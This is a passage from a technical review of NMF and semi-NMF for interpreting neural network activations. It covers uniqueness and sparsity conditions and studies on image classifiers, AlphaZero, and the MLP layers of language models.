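A component's contribution to a neuron in a given sample can't exceed the neuron's activation in that sample. For example, a component with a large value for neuron 7 can't appear in a sample where neuron 7 is inactive. However, a component need not occur alone in any sample. In the two-neuron example, (1,0) is an allowed component even though neuron 2 is active in every sample.

The non-negativity constraint also produces zeros. Suppose the components are f1 and f2 and a new sample is (4,1). The unconstrained solution is 2.33 of f1 and −0.67 of f2. Since the second coefficient can't be negative, its best value is exactly 0, and the first becomes 1.8. Other entries that would have been negative tend to become zero in the same way. Gillis gives the general rule that, at a solution, each entry of C and D is either zero or at a point where a small change has no first-order effect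 on the error. PCA allows negative entries, so its entries are rarely exactly zero. Zeros make both matrices simpler to describe, because a sample then contains only some of the components and a component involves only some of the neurons.

However, the number of zeros depends on the data. Barez and colleagues list limited sparsity among NMF's weaknesses, since its objective does not reward sparsity. If NMF returns the raw neurons in the two-neuron example, C has no zeros.

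An NMF coefficient can be read as the amount of a component in a sample. Zero means that the component is absent, whereas in PCA it means that the sample is average along that component. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) points out that the coefficients become proportions if each sample's coefficients must also add up to 1. NMF then works as soft clustering, in which a sample can belong partly to several groups. Amounts of different components are comparable only after rescaling the components to a common size.

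ReLU outputs are non-negative, and Collins and colleagues give this as the reason that NMF suits image networks that use ReLU. The residual stream has both positive and negative entries, as do MLP activations in many language models. Shifting or clipping these activations to make them non-negative, as NMF requires, may distort the structure that a researcher wants to find. Semi-NMF avoids this step because it requires only the coefficients to be non-negative.

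### Parts of faces

The best-known evidence for these arguments is an experiment that Lee and Seung published in 1999. They ran PCA and NMF, with 49 components each, on 2,429 greyscale photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. The pixels took the place of neurons, so X had 2,429 rows and 361 columns.

Some of PCA's components looked like distorted whole faces, and many had no obvious visual meaning. To reconstruct one face, PCA added and subtracted all of them. NMF's components were patches showing mouths, noses and other facial parts in several positions and shapes, and each face used only some of them. Fu and colleagues credit this experiment with bringing NMF to wide attention. They again obtained facial parts from 13,232 larger photographs, using the same number of components.

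Local components also help when part of a face is covered. If a new photograph shows someone in sunglasses, the components for the mouth can still fit the lower half of the face. A whole-face component has a single coefficient, so when the sunglasses change it, the reconstruction of the mouth changes too.

The experiment's conditions were favourable: all the faces looked straight ahead and the researchers had aligned them by hand, so a given pixel showed roughly the same part of the face every time. Lee and Seung warned that the method might not find the parts of objects photographed from very different angles. A detector deep in an image network may be a better unit than a pixel here, because it can respond to an ear in many positions. The claim that the patches are the parts of a face also rests only on visual judgement, because nobody had a list of true components to compare them with.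 Later theorists therefore studied when NMF would recover such a list.

### Many cones fit the two-neuron data

The sums of f1 and f2 with non-negative coefficients form a cone, a wedge with its tip at zero and edges along f1 and f2. In general, C ≥ 0 means that every sample lies inside the cone that the components span, and D ≥ 0 means that this cone lies inside the region where no neuron's activation is negative. An exact NMF is any cone with k edges that contains all the samples and lies inside that region.

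In the two-neuron example, samples 1 and 2 lie along (2,1), and samples 3 and 4 lie along (1,2). The two neuron axes bound the allowed region, so one edge of the cone can lie anywhere from (2,1) to (1,0), and the other anywhere from (1,2) to (0,1). All these cones give zero reconstruction error. The coefficients in the table are calculated with each component scaled to length 1.

| Directions of the components | Angle between them | Coefficients of sample 1 | Sum of all coefficients |
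|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) and (1,2) | 37° | 2.24 and 0 | 13.4 |
| (4,1) and (1,4) | 62° | 1.92 and 0.55 | 14.8 |
| (1,0) and (1,2) | 63° | 1.50 and 1.12 | 14.6 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 90° | 2 and 1 | 18 |

Because NMF does not require directions to be at right angles, it can return the correct directions, f1 and f2, which PCA could not. But it can also return the raw neurons, since both answers satisfy the objective equally well.

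The start then determines which factorisation NMF finds. With the SVD-based start, the first component is (1,1)/√2. The second singular component is (1,−1)/√2, with positive coefficients for samples 1 and 2 and negative ones for samples 3 and 4. Its positive and negative parts are equally large, so the software has to break a tie. If it keeps the positive part, the second component starts as neuron 1 alone, with coefficients of zero for samples 3 and 4. Multiplicative updates can't change any of these zeros, so the only exact factorisation still possible is the third row of the table, neuron 1 and f2. Keeping the negative part would lead to neuron 2 and f1 instead. Either way, every run would give the same result, with one of the two components wrong.

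### When the answer is unique and correct

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) was the first systematic treatment of this question. It begins with a case in which NMF fails. Suppose every activation is strictly positive and there are as many components as neurons. The raw neurons are then one exact factorisation. Adding a small amount δ to every entry of every component narrows the cone slightly, but the cone still contains all the samples because they were well inside it. In the two-neuron example, the components become (1 + δ, δ) and (δ, 1 + δ). They equal the raw neurons at δ = 0 and f1 and f2 at δ = 1, and they fit the data exactly for every δ from 0 to 1.

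To get a unique answer, something has to stop the cone from widening and something has to stop it from narrowing. Add two neurons to the example, one that responds only to f1 and one that responds only to f2. The features are now

f1 = (2,1,1,0) and f2 = (1,2,0,1)

The four samples still lie in the plane that f1 and f2 span, so in any exact factorisation with k = 2, each component has the form af1 + bf2. The third neuron's entry in such a component is a, and the fourth neuron's is b. Neither can be negative, so every component lies in the cone between f1 and f2. Samples 1 and 2 lie on one edge of this cone and samples 3 and 4 on the other, so one component must lie along each edge, and NMF has to return f1 and f2.

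Donoho and Stodden prove a more general result of this kind for images made of several parts, each of which can take several positions. They require three things:

- Every image is a sum of parts in particular positions, with no negative pixels or coefficients.
- Every part in every position has a private pixel, which is on when that part is in that position and off for everything else.
- The dataset includes every combination of positions.

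Under these conditions, an exact NMF with one component for each part in each position recovers all of these components, up to order and scale. The components don't have to be statistically independent, and here they can't be, because an arm can be in only one position at a time.

To test the theory, they drew a stick figure whose four limbs could each take four positions, with one image for each of the 256 combinations. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the theory's conditions because it is in every image. Every image shows the left arm in exactly one position, for example, so adding the torso to all four left-arm components reproduces the images just as well as giving the torso its own component. A group of neurons that is active on every sample would cause the same ambiguity in activations.

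These conditions are hard to meet in a network. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a feature may have no private neuron, meaning one that responds to that feature and no other. If every feature did have a private neuron, a person could detect the features without NMF, though NMF would still be useful for showing which other neurons take part. Sampling every combination of features is also impractical, because fifty features that can each be present or absent have about 10¹⁵ combinations. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them doesn't prove that a factorisation is wrong.

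### Pure samples and well-spread samples

Other conditions concern the samples instead of the neurons. Fu and colleagues discuss data in which every component has at least one pure sample, which contains only that component. (They call this separability, a word that Donoho and Stodden use for private pixels.) The components are then already rows of X, and the task is to find those rows.

This is a much easier problem. Gillis describes the successive projection algorithm, which picks the longest row, removes its direction from all the others, and repeats this until it has picked k rows. In the two-neuron example, after rescaling each row to add up to 1, it picks a row along f1 and then one along f2, or the reverse. It needs no starting point and is very fast. But each component is based on a single row, so an unusual row can distort the result, and activation matrices have many unusual rows.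 Pure samples are also implausible in a language model, where a single token has a language, a grammatical role and a topic all at once. NMF found facial parts in the face experiment without pure samples, since, as Gillis notes, no photograph contained only a nose.

Fu and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which they call "sufficiently scattered". With three components, each sample can be drawn as a point in a triangle, placed according to its proportions. Pure samples lie at the corners, and samples that lack one component lie on the edges. The condition requires the samples to surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and a further technical requirement excludes borderline cases. For each component, some samples must therefore lack it, with enough variety in their mixtures of the other two, but no sample has to be pure. With only two components, the condition is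 no weaker, because it requires a pure sample of each.

An example from Gillis shows what happens when the spread is too small. Three neurons have these activations:

| Sample | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one exact factorisation, each of the three features is a single neuron, and the first three samples contain two features each. In another, the first three samples are the components, and sample 4 contains half of each. The matrix is not strictly positive, but its zeros are not enough to make the factorisation unique. If the true features are the neurons, the samples touch the middle of every edge of the triangle but do not surround the circle.

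The scattering condition describes only the coefficients, so a method needs a rule that uses it. De Handschutter and colleagues describe one such rule, minimum-volume NMF, which minimises the space its components enclose. It would return f1 and f2 in the two-neuron example. For Gillis's matrix it would return the first three samples, which is wrong if the neurons are the true features. The condition can't be checked directly from X because it refers to the true coefficients, which are unknown.

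### Adding a sparsity penalty

The more common remedy is to penalise large coefficients:

minimise ‖X − CD‖² + λ(sum of all entries of C)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The components must have a fixed size. Otherwise the algorithm could make the penalty as small as it liked by shrinking C and enlarging D, with no change to their product.

With components of length 1, the last column of the earlier table gives the penalty for each exact factorisation. The penalty is lowest for f1 and f2, at 13.4, compared with 18 for the raw neurons and values in between for the other two. This is because a sample that lies along a component needs only one coefficient, equal to the sample's length. If the same sample is built from two components that point to either side of it, their coefficients add up to more than that length.

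How the components are scaled matters as much as the penalty. If each component's entries add up to 1, instead of its length being 1, each unit of coefficient adds one unit to the total activation. The coefficients of any exact factorisation then add up to 18, the sum of the entries in X, so the penalty is the same for f1 and f2 as for the raw neurons. Two people could therefore run "sparse NMF" on the same matrix, with different default settings in their software, and get different components.

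The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. In the two-neuron example, a small λ leaves the directions of f1 and f2 unchanged but makes every nonzero coefficient too small by λ/2. To get accurate amounts, one can refit C afterwards without the penalty, keeping D fixed.

Sparsity does not guarantee the right features either. Suppose f1 and f2 always occur together, and the only samples are 3f1 + f2 = (7,5) and f1 + 3f2 = (5,7). The coefficients add up to 17.9 with unit-length components along f1 and f2, but 17.2 with unit-length components along the two samples, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the mixtures. Each mixture would have a tidy set of top examples, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake. Collecting inputs that contain one feature without the other would fix this, but only someone who already suspected the mixture would know which inputs to collect.

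### What NMF gives up

PCA can represent opposites, such as formal and informal writing, with the two ends of one component. NMF coefficients can't be negative, so each end needs its own component. This is an improvement if the network represents two separate features, which a single PCA component would have merged. If the network represents one scale, NMF splits it in two and uses up one more of the k components. One sign of a split scale is a pair of columns in C that are almost never positive in the same sample, although two separate features that exclude each other would look the same.

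NMF's components also have no natural order. You can sort them by the total squared size of their contributions, but these sizes don't sum to the total when the components overlap. For the components along (4,1) and (1,4), the two contributions account for 80% of the total squared size of X, and their overlap accounts for the rest. NMF has no equivalent of PC1, and dropping the smallest component doesn't give the best factorisation with one fewer component.

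An NMF solution with ten components need not contain the components of the solution with five. In the two-neuron example, the best component for k = 1 is (1,1)/√2, the same as the first component of the uncentred SVD, and it leaves 10% of the squared size unexplained. With k = 2, no exact factorisation includes (1,1), because that direction lies between the samples and the cone's edges have to lie on or beyond them. For this reason Collins and colleagues ran a separate factorisation for each value of k, and anyone who interprets components at k = 5 has to start again at k = 10.

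One way to get nested solutions is to factorise twice. First find ten components, X ≈ C₁D₁, and then factorise the coefficients with five, C₁ ≈ C₂D₂. Together these give

X ≈ C₂(D₂D₁)

The five rows of D₂D₁ are non-negative mixtures of the ten original components, so a person can see which fine components make up each coarse one. De Handschutter and colleagues survey such methods under the name of deep matrix factorisation. Some of these methods readjust the earlier factors after computing the later ones, because otherwise the second step could not correct the first. The method always produces nested components, so finding them is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network. De Handschutter and colleagues also note that the theory of when such factorisations are unique is still largely missing.

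## NMF on image and chess networks

Many early uses of NMF for interpretability were on convolutional networks that process images or chess positions. Their ReLU activations are already non-negative, and a person can view each column of C as a heat map of where the component occurs. The studies used only 1 to 50 components so that people could inspect them one at a time.

However, people can infer too much from a heat map. If it covers a dog's head, the component is present there, but the network may not use that component to recognise dogs. The first studies relied mostly on looking at these maps. Later studies tested under controlled conditions whether people could interpret the components.

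### Matching parts across photographs

Collins and colleagues stacked the activations at each position in several photographs of one subject into one matrix, so that a single component could mark the same part in every photograph. They called this method Deep Feature Factorization. They took the activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs.

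With one component, the heat map for a gymnast covered most of her body. Two components separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The method worked on sets of as few as five pictures and on subjects, such as pyramids, that were not among the classes the network had learned.

Collins and colleagues concluded that the activations form a hierarchy of clusters. The nesting is some evidence for this, because they ran a separate factorisation for each k, so the components at k = 3 didn't have to subdivide those at k = 2. But adding components tends to produce smaller regions in any data. For motorbikes, two of the components divided the wheels into top and bottom halves, and it isn't clear that the network represents these as separate parts.

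The researchers scored each heat map by turning it into a mask and comparing it with an outline drawn by a person. The score, intersection over union, is the area inside both shapes divided by the area inside either. The table gives the scores for whole objects at k = 1. The refined version adjusts the coarse heat map to follow edges in the photograph.

| Photographs | NMF heat map | Refined heat map | Best earlier method |
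|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| Pyramids | 57% | 70% | 57% |
| Statue of Liberty | 49% | 62% | 94% |
| Gymnast | 43% | 52% | 94% |
| Taj Mahal | 41% | 51% | 91% |

Collins and colleagues call these results comparable with earlier methods, but that overstates the results on three of the five sets. The scoring may partly explain the weaker results. Each mask kept roughly the top quarter of the heat map's values, regardless of the object's size. If a part fills only 5% of the pictures, a mask that fills 25% can score at most 20%, even if it covers the part completely.

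They had better results with cows. After looking at only five of about 140 pictures, they labelled three components as head, neck and torso, and legs. These scored 41%, 59% and 22%, against 42%, 61% and 31% for a method trained on labelled parts. The gap was larger for horses, where the head scored 29% against the trained method's 47%. On a standard test of drawing boxes around objects from 20 classes, the refined maps found 43.5% of the objects, slightly above the previous best of 42.0%. The rate ranged from 8% for chairs to 75% for cats.

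These scores show that some components line up with parts that people recognise, at least in the VGG networks. ResNet-101, a newer network, scored distinctly lower. Collins and colleagues compared NMF only with other segmentation methods, not with PCA or clustering on the same activations, so the scores don't show that non-negativity was responsible for the alignment.

### Six groups for one photograph

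*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factorises the activations for each photograph separately. The resulting components, called neuron groups, summarise what GoogLeNet detected in that photograph and, according to the article, would not be effective if reused on another. The accompanying code, built on the visualisation library Lucid, uses six groups for a picture of a dog and a cat and five for a picture of flowers.

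The code displays each group in two ways. The column of C becomes a heat map, and the row of D becomes an icon, an artificial image that the software optimises to activate that combination of channels. It then estimates how much each group contributed to a class. If gᵢₘ is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel m at position i, the estimate for group j is

Σᵢ Σₘ cᵢⱼdⱼₘgᵢₘ

This is the group's share of the activations multiplied by how strongly the class score responds to them. The code sorts the groups from left to right by where each is strongest in the picture:

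| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (leftmost) | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 (rightmost) | −2.12 | 0.77 |

A person can quickly see that groups 1 and 2 favour the dog, groups 5 and 6 favour the cat, and group 4 does little to decide between them because it supports both classes almost equally.

Grouping channels loses detail because each group has only one total for each class. If half of a group's channels support "Labrador" and half oppose it, the total may be close to zero. More groups would preserve more of these differences but would take longer to read. The article presents this as a tradeoff that depends on the purpose of the display, and doesn't measure how much information is lost at six groups.

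The article's examples are demonstrations, and it describes its interfaces as speculative. It uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the groups may be easier to interpret than in other networks. The contribution estimates also rely on a linear approximation of the rest of the network, which is less accurate for layers further from the output.

### Reading AlphaZero's board

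Components found in networks trained on photographs may look familiar because people chose the classes that the networks learned. In contrast, DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess entirely through games against itself, so it never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, mainly looked for known chess concepts in its activations, but they also used NMF to look for structure they had not specified in advance.

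Each of the network's 20 blocks outputs 256 non-negative channels for every square of the board. With 10,000 chess positions of 64 squares each, the activation matrix for one block has 640,000 rows and 256 columns. McGrath and colleagues used 36 components per block, 720 in total. They laid each component's coefficients over the board for 50 random positions and looked for a rule that explained the pattern.

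Some components were easy to interpret. In the first block, one marked squares that the player could reach by a diagonal move towards the upper right, but only up to three squares away. Convolutions pass information between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to represent a bishop's moves across the whole board. In the third block, a component appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, including capturing an undefended queen.

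The components for possible moves are perhaps the least surprising, because the network has to give legal moves a high probability. A component that counts the opponent's possible moves to a square is more interesting, because the network's output does not directly require that count.

Most components in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. They may have used the wrong number of components, the components may be too complex to understand without tracing them from earlier blocks, or the activations at a square may no longer describe that square. Every block has the same 8 by 8 layout and adds to the output of the previous one, which encourages activations to stay aligned with the board but doesn't guarantee it. If a late block stores information about the king's safety on an unrelated square, a heat map will be misleading.

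The interpretations of the early components held in most of the random positions, which is better evidence than a few selected boards. McGrath and colleagues still regard an interpretation as definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input. Such validation is unusually easy in chess. A short program can count the opponent's possible moves to each square, so one could correlate the count with the coefficients, then add or remove an attacking piece and check whether the coefficient changes as predicted. McGrath and colleagues don't report such a test for the NMF components.

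### Can people recognise the components?

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They took all the photographs from one class, stacked the activations from every position in the network's last convolutional layer, and factorised the result with each method. K-means is also a factorisation, in which each sample has a coefficient of 1 for one component and 0 for the rest.

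The last layer has a convenient property. The networks they studied average its activations over all positions and then apply a linear function, so the score for a class is x̄·w + b, where x̄ is the average activation vector and w holds the class's weights. Substituting the factorisation for x̄ gives

score ≈ c̄₁(d₁·w) + c̄₂(d₂·w) + … + c̄ₖ(dₖ·w) + b

where c̄ⱼ is the average coefficient of component j in the image. The importance of a component for the class is therefore dⱼ·w, the same for every image. The only error in the formula comes from the part of the activations that the factorisation fails to reconstruct.

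Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this error by feeding the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network and checking whether its predictions changed. They tested 5 to 50 components on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 200 bird species. PCA preserved the predictions best, with NMF close behind and clustering worst. The gap between PCA and NMF widened with more components.

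They then recruited 157 people online to test interpretability. Each person saw a photograph with the region for one component highlighted, and five rows of example images for five components from the same class. The task was to pick the row that matched the highlighted region, so guessing would give 20%. The average accuracies were:

| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
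| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA by a wide and statistically significant margin in all three cases. It beat clustering significantly only on Inception-V3. The participants also described each component in a word or two. Their descriptions agreed significantly more for NMF than for PCA, but only on the birds.

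People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs, those who saw PCA components and those who saw NMF components both reported 78% confidence, but the PCA group was right only half as often. A researcher who feels sure of a component's meaning after looking at its top images may also be wrong.

The display probably favoured NMF because it showed only the images and regions with the highest coefficients, which leaves out the negative end of a PCA component. The experiment shows that PCA components are hard to recognise from their highest coefficients, but people might do better if they saw both ends.

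### Can people predict the network?

Recognising a component is easier than using it to understand a network. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested whether components help people predict what a classifier will do. Their method collects images the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, takes random crops of them, and averages each crop's activations over all positions. Each average becomes one row of X, and NMF finds 25 components.

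Fel and colleagues argue that factorising separate positions, as Zhang and colleagues did, treats grass at the top of a picture as a different concept from grass at the bottom. But this should happen only if the network's activations for grass depend on where the grass is, because NMF does not use the position each row came from.

If a component is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. To rank components by importance, it multiplies the coefficients by random numbers m₁ to mₖ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score Y. The importance of component j is

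E[Var(Y | all multipliers except mⱼ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains in the score when every multiplier except mⱼ is fixed. It is zero if the network ignores the component. The measure depends on how the network responds to a change, unlike a heat map. It worked better than an earlier gradient-based ranking for both PCA and NMF components, so this result supports the ranking method but is little evidence for which factorisation to use.

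In the main experiment, people studied images with a classifier's predictions and an explanation, and then predicted the classifier's output on new images without an explanation. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means no benefit. The comparison methods were heat maps of important pixels and ACE, an older method that clusters image segments.

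| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pixel heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, components only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, components and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people predict the outputs of the husky and wolf classifier, which had a bias for them to discover. By the last session, people who used CRAFT predicted 95.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best pixel heat map. For foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none.

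Only about 20 to 30 people used each concept method in each task, and the results for pixel heat maps and for no explanation seem to come from an earlier experiment with the same design. The study didn't test PCA components. CRAFT differs from ACE in how it selects image regions as well as how it factorises them, so its advantage can't be credited to NMF alone.

A separate experiment with 73 volunteers tested whether the components were coherent. Each person saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different component of the same class. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and others 61%, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Splitting components in an earlier layer raised these figures to 75% and 67%, but the improvement for experts was not statistically significant.

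The volunteers also saw a crop beside the larger group and the subgroup that contained it, and about three-quarters said the subgroup was the better match. This is weaker evidence because a narrower group of similar crops would usually look like a better match even if the network made no such distinction.

Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The components changed drastically and mostly grouped crops by colour, which shows that the usual components depend on training. But even an untrained network can produce groups with something visible in common, so coherence alone is not evidence that a network has learned a concept.

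### Stability across samples

In a later comparison, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, measured properties that do not depend on human judgement. They applied PCA, NMF and k-means to the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. To measure instability, they extracted components from different subsets of the images, matched them up, and calculated how far their directions differed. The ranges cover the three networks:

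| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0% | 0.38–0.43 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 44–68% | 0.14–0.17 |
| K-means | 0.66–0.84 | 95% | 0.04–0.08 |

In each network, NMF's error was only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than PCA's, and its components were much more stable. PCA's instability could come from many of its eigenvalues being close together, and some of it could come from the arbitrary signs of its components, if the comparison counted a reversed component as a different one. Stability doesn't establish that the components are correct, since a method can produce the same wrong components on every subset.

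According to the comparison, PCA can also miss the feature that best defines a class when it is run on that class alone. If every photograph of a dog contains a dog's head, that feature may hardly vary, and centring removes whatever is constant. NMF does not centre the data, so it can still return the feature.

These results come from late layers of image classifiers, usually for one class at a time. *CRAFT* requires non-negative activations, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the same requirement for the method. Researchers can use semi-NMF when activations have negative entries. A 2026 comparison on vision models uses it alongside PCA and SAEs.

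## Semi-NMF on language models

The ReLU image networks in these studies have non-negative activations, but most language models do not. GPT-2 uses the GELU activation function, which turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, never below about −0.17. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have gated MLPs, in which each hidden activation is the product of two numbers. One of these can be positive or negative, so the activation can be large in either direction.

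### Clip, shift, split or relax

Ecco, a software library for examining language models, sets GPT-2's negative activations to zero and then runs ordinary NMF, with ten components by default. This changes each entry only slightly with GELU, but in a gated MLP it could set about half of the entries to zero.

Shifting adds a constant to every entry so that the smallest becomes zero. Splitting gives each neuron two columns, one for its positive values and one for the size of its negative values. Semi-NMF leaves X unchanged and requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, so the components can have any sign.

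Suppose, for example, that a layer represents two features, f1 = (3,1) and f2 = (−1,2), and that a sample containing both has the activations f1 + f2 = (2,3). The table shows what each treatment does to a sample with f1, a sample with f2 and a sample with both. (After splitting, the four numbers are neuron 1 positive, neuron 1 negative, neuron 2 positive and neuron 2 negative.)

| Treatment | f1 alone | f2 alone | Both | Sum of the first two |
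|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (semi-NMF) | (3,1) | (−1,2) | (2,3) | (2,3) |
| Clip | (3,1) | (0,2) | (2,3) | (3,3) |
| Shift by 1 | (4,2) | (0,3) | (3,4) | (4,5) |
| Split | (3,0,1,0) | (0,1,2,0) | (2,0,3,0) | (3,1,3,0) |

The sample that contains both features equals the sum of f1 and f2 only in the untreated activations. Splitting loses no information, since subtracting the negative columns from the positive ones recovers X. But f1 raises neuron 1 by more than f2 lowers it, so the sample that contains both has a zero in neuron 1's negative column, and two components matching the split features could not reconstruct it exactly. After shifting, a constant component (1,1) would correct the sum, but NMF still could not return f2, which has a negative entry.

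Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, tested shifting on two datasets with mixed signs, neither from a neural network. They used the coefficients to assign samples to clusters and compared the clusters with known classes. Shifting reduced semi-NMF's accuracy from 59% to 50% on a dataset of waveforms. They also report a drop from 73% to 65% on radar measurements of the ionosphere, but their main results give 59% for semi-NMF on the same data unshifted, which would mean that shifting improved accuracy. The waveform result is therefore more reliable.

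### The objective and its updates

Semi-NMF solves

minimise ‖X − CD‖² subject to C ≥ 0

Ding and colleagues arrived at semi-NMF by relaxing k-means clustering. In k-means, the cluster centres can have negative entries but the coefficients cannot, and each sample belongs to one cluster. Semi-NMF lets a sample belong to several clusters, by any non-negative amount.

Their algorithm starts from a k-means solution and adds 0.2 to every coefficient, so that none begins at zero. It then alternates between D and C. With C fixed, nothing restricts D, so ordinary least squares gives the best components in one step:

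D ← (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX

With D fixed, the algorithm multiplies each coefficient by a ratio. Write A⁺ for a matrix A with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ for the sizes of those negative entries, so that A = A⁺ − A⁻. The update is

Cᵢⱼ ← Cᵢⱼ × √{ [(XDᵀ)⁺ + C(DDᵀ)⁻]ᵢⱼ / [(XDᵀ)⁻ + C(DDᵀ)⁺]ᵢⱼ }

The terms in the numerator increase the coefficient, and those in the denominator decrease it. One numerator term is large when the sample points along component j, and the other when components pointing the opposite way are present and partly cancel component j. If nothing is negative, the ratio reduces to Lee and Seung's, but the square root makes the step smaller.

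For the sample (2,3) from the table, we fix the components at f1 and f2 and start both coefficients at 0.5. The sample's dot products with f1 and f2 are 9 and 4. The components' dot products with themselves are 10 and 5, and their dot product with each other is −1. The ratio for f1 is (9 + 0.5)/(0.5 × 10) = 1.9, and multiplying the coefficient of f1 by the square root of this ratio raises it to 0.69. The coefficient of f2 rises to 0.67, and the squared error falls from 3.25 to 1.30. With further updates, both coefficients approach 1, where the ratios equal 1 and the updates no longer change the coefficients.

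Ding and colleagues prove that neither step can increase the error. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that this does not guarantee convergence to a stationary point. As in NMF, the multiplicative step converges slowly and cannot change a coefficient once it reaches zero. In semi-NMF, its denominator can also be zero. Gillis and Kumar therefore update the coefficients as HALS does.

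### Factorising MLP activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran the main test of semi-NMF on language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They decomposed the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, one layer at a time. Their dataset was small. They picked 20 concepts and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each, for a total of 200 sentences. Each token gave one row of X. They used 100, 200, 300 and 400 components.

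They also added a constraint that ordinary semi-NMF lacks. At every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each component by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They kept 1% of the entries for Llama and Gemma, and 5% for the smaller GPT-2. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons, so each component has nonzero entries for about 143 of them.

To find what component dⱼ adds to the residual stream, they multiplied it by the layer's output weights:

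fⱼ = dⱼW_out

This gives each component two descriptions. Its column of C shows the tokens on which its neurons were active together, and applying the logit lens to fⱼ shows which words the component promotes. In Llama, the top inputs for one component all contained forms of the word "resonate". The top inputs for another were about establishing or implementing something ("the police enacted curfews"), and those for a third were about historical records.

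### Detecting a concept in new sentences

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each component from its top inputs, followed by five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the component and every token's activations, and kept the highest value in each sentence. If a₁ is the average for the fitting sentences and a₀ the average for the neutral ones, the detection score is

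log(a₁/a₀)

More than 75% of the components scored above zero across the tested layers of Llama and Gemma. In Llama, the average score with 100 components was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, similarities were roughly 20, 2.2 and 1.6 times as high for fitting sentences as for neutral ones. Because the score is based on a ratio, it can be large even when both similarities are small, if the neutral one is close to zero. More components generally gave higher scores, but they gave lower scores in layer 12 of Gemma.

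Semi-NMF scored about as well as Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and sometimes better. It scored higher than SAEs that the researchers trained on the same activations, with 100 directions each.

Neither comparison is even. The public SAEs learned very large sets of directions from general text, and the test used a random 100 from each layer. Semi-NMF's 100 components were fitted to only 200 sentences written around clear themes, which probably made them easier to label. The small SAEs were trained on the same 200 sentences, but SAEs usually need far more data. The researchers trained 252 small SAEs and struggled to find settings that kept directions from being too dense or permanently inactive. This is good evidence that semi-NMF works better than SAEs on small datasets, which makes it useful for studying a narrow topic.

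### Steering towards a concept

A component can detect a concept without affecting what the model writes, so Shafran and colleagues also amplified each component while the model continued the words "I think that". They set the strength of the amplification to reach seven target values of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities changed. At each strength, they tried both the component's direction and its negative, generating eight continuations for each, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and on how fluent it was. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Each component's final score is its best result across the 14 combinations of strength and sign.

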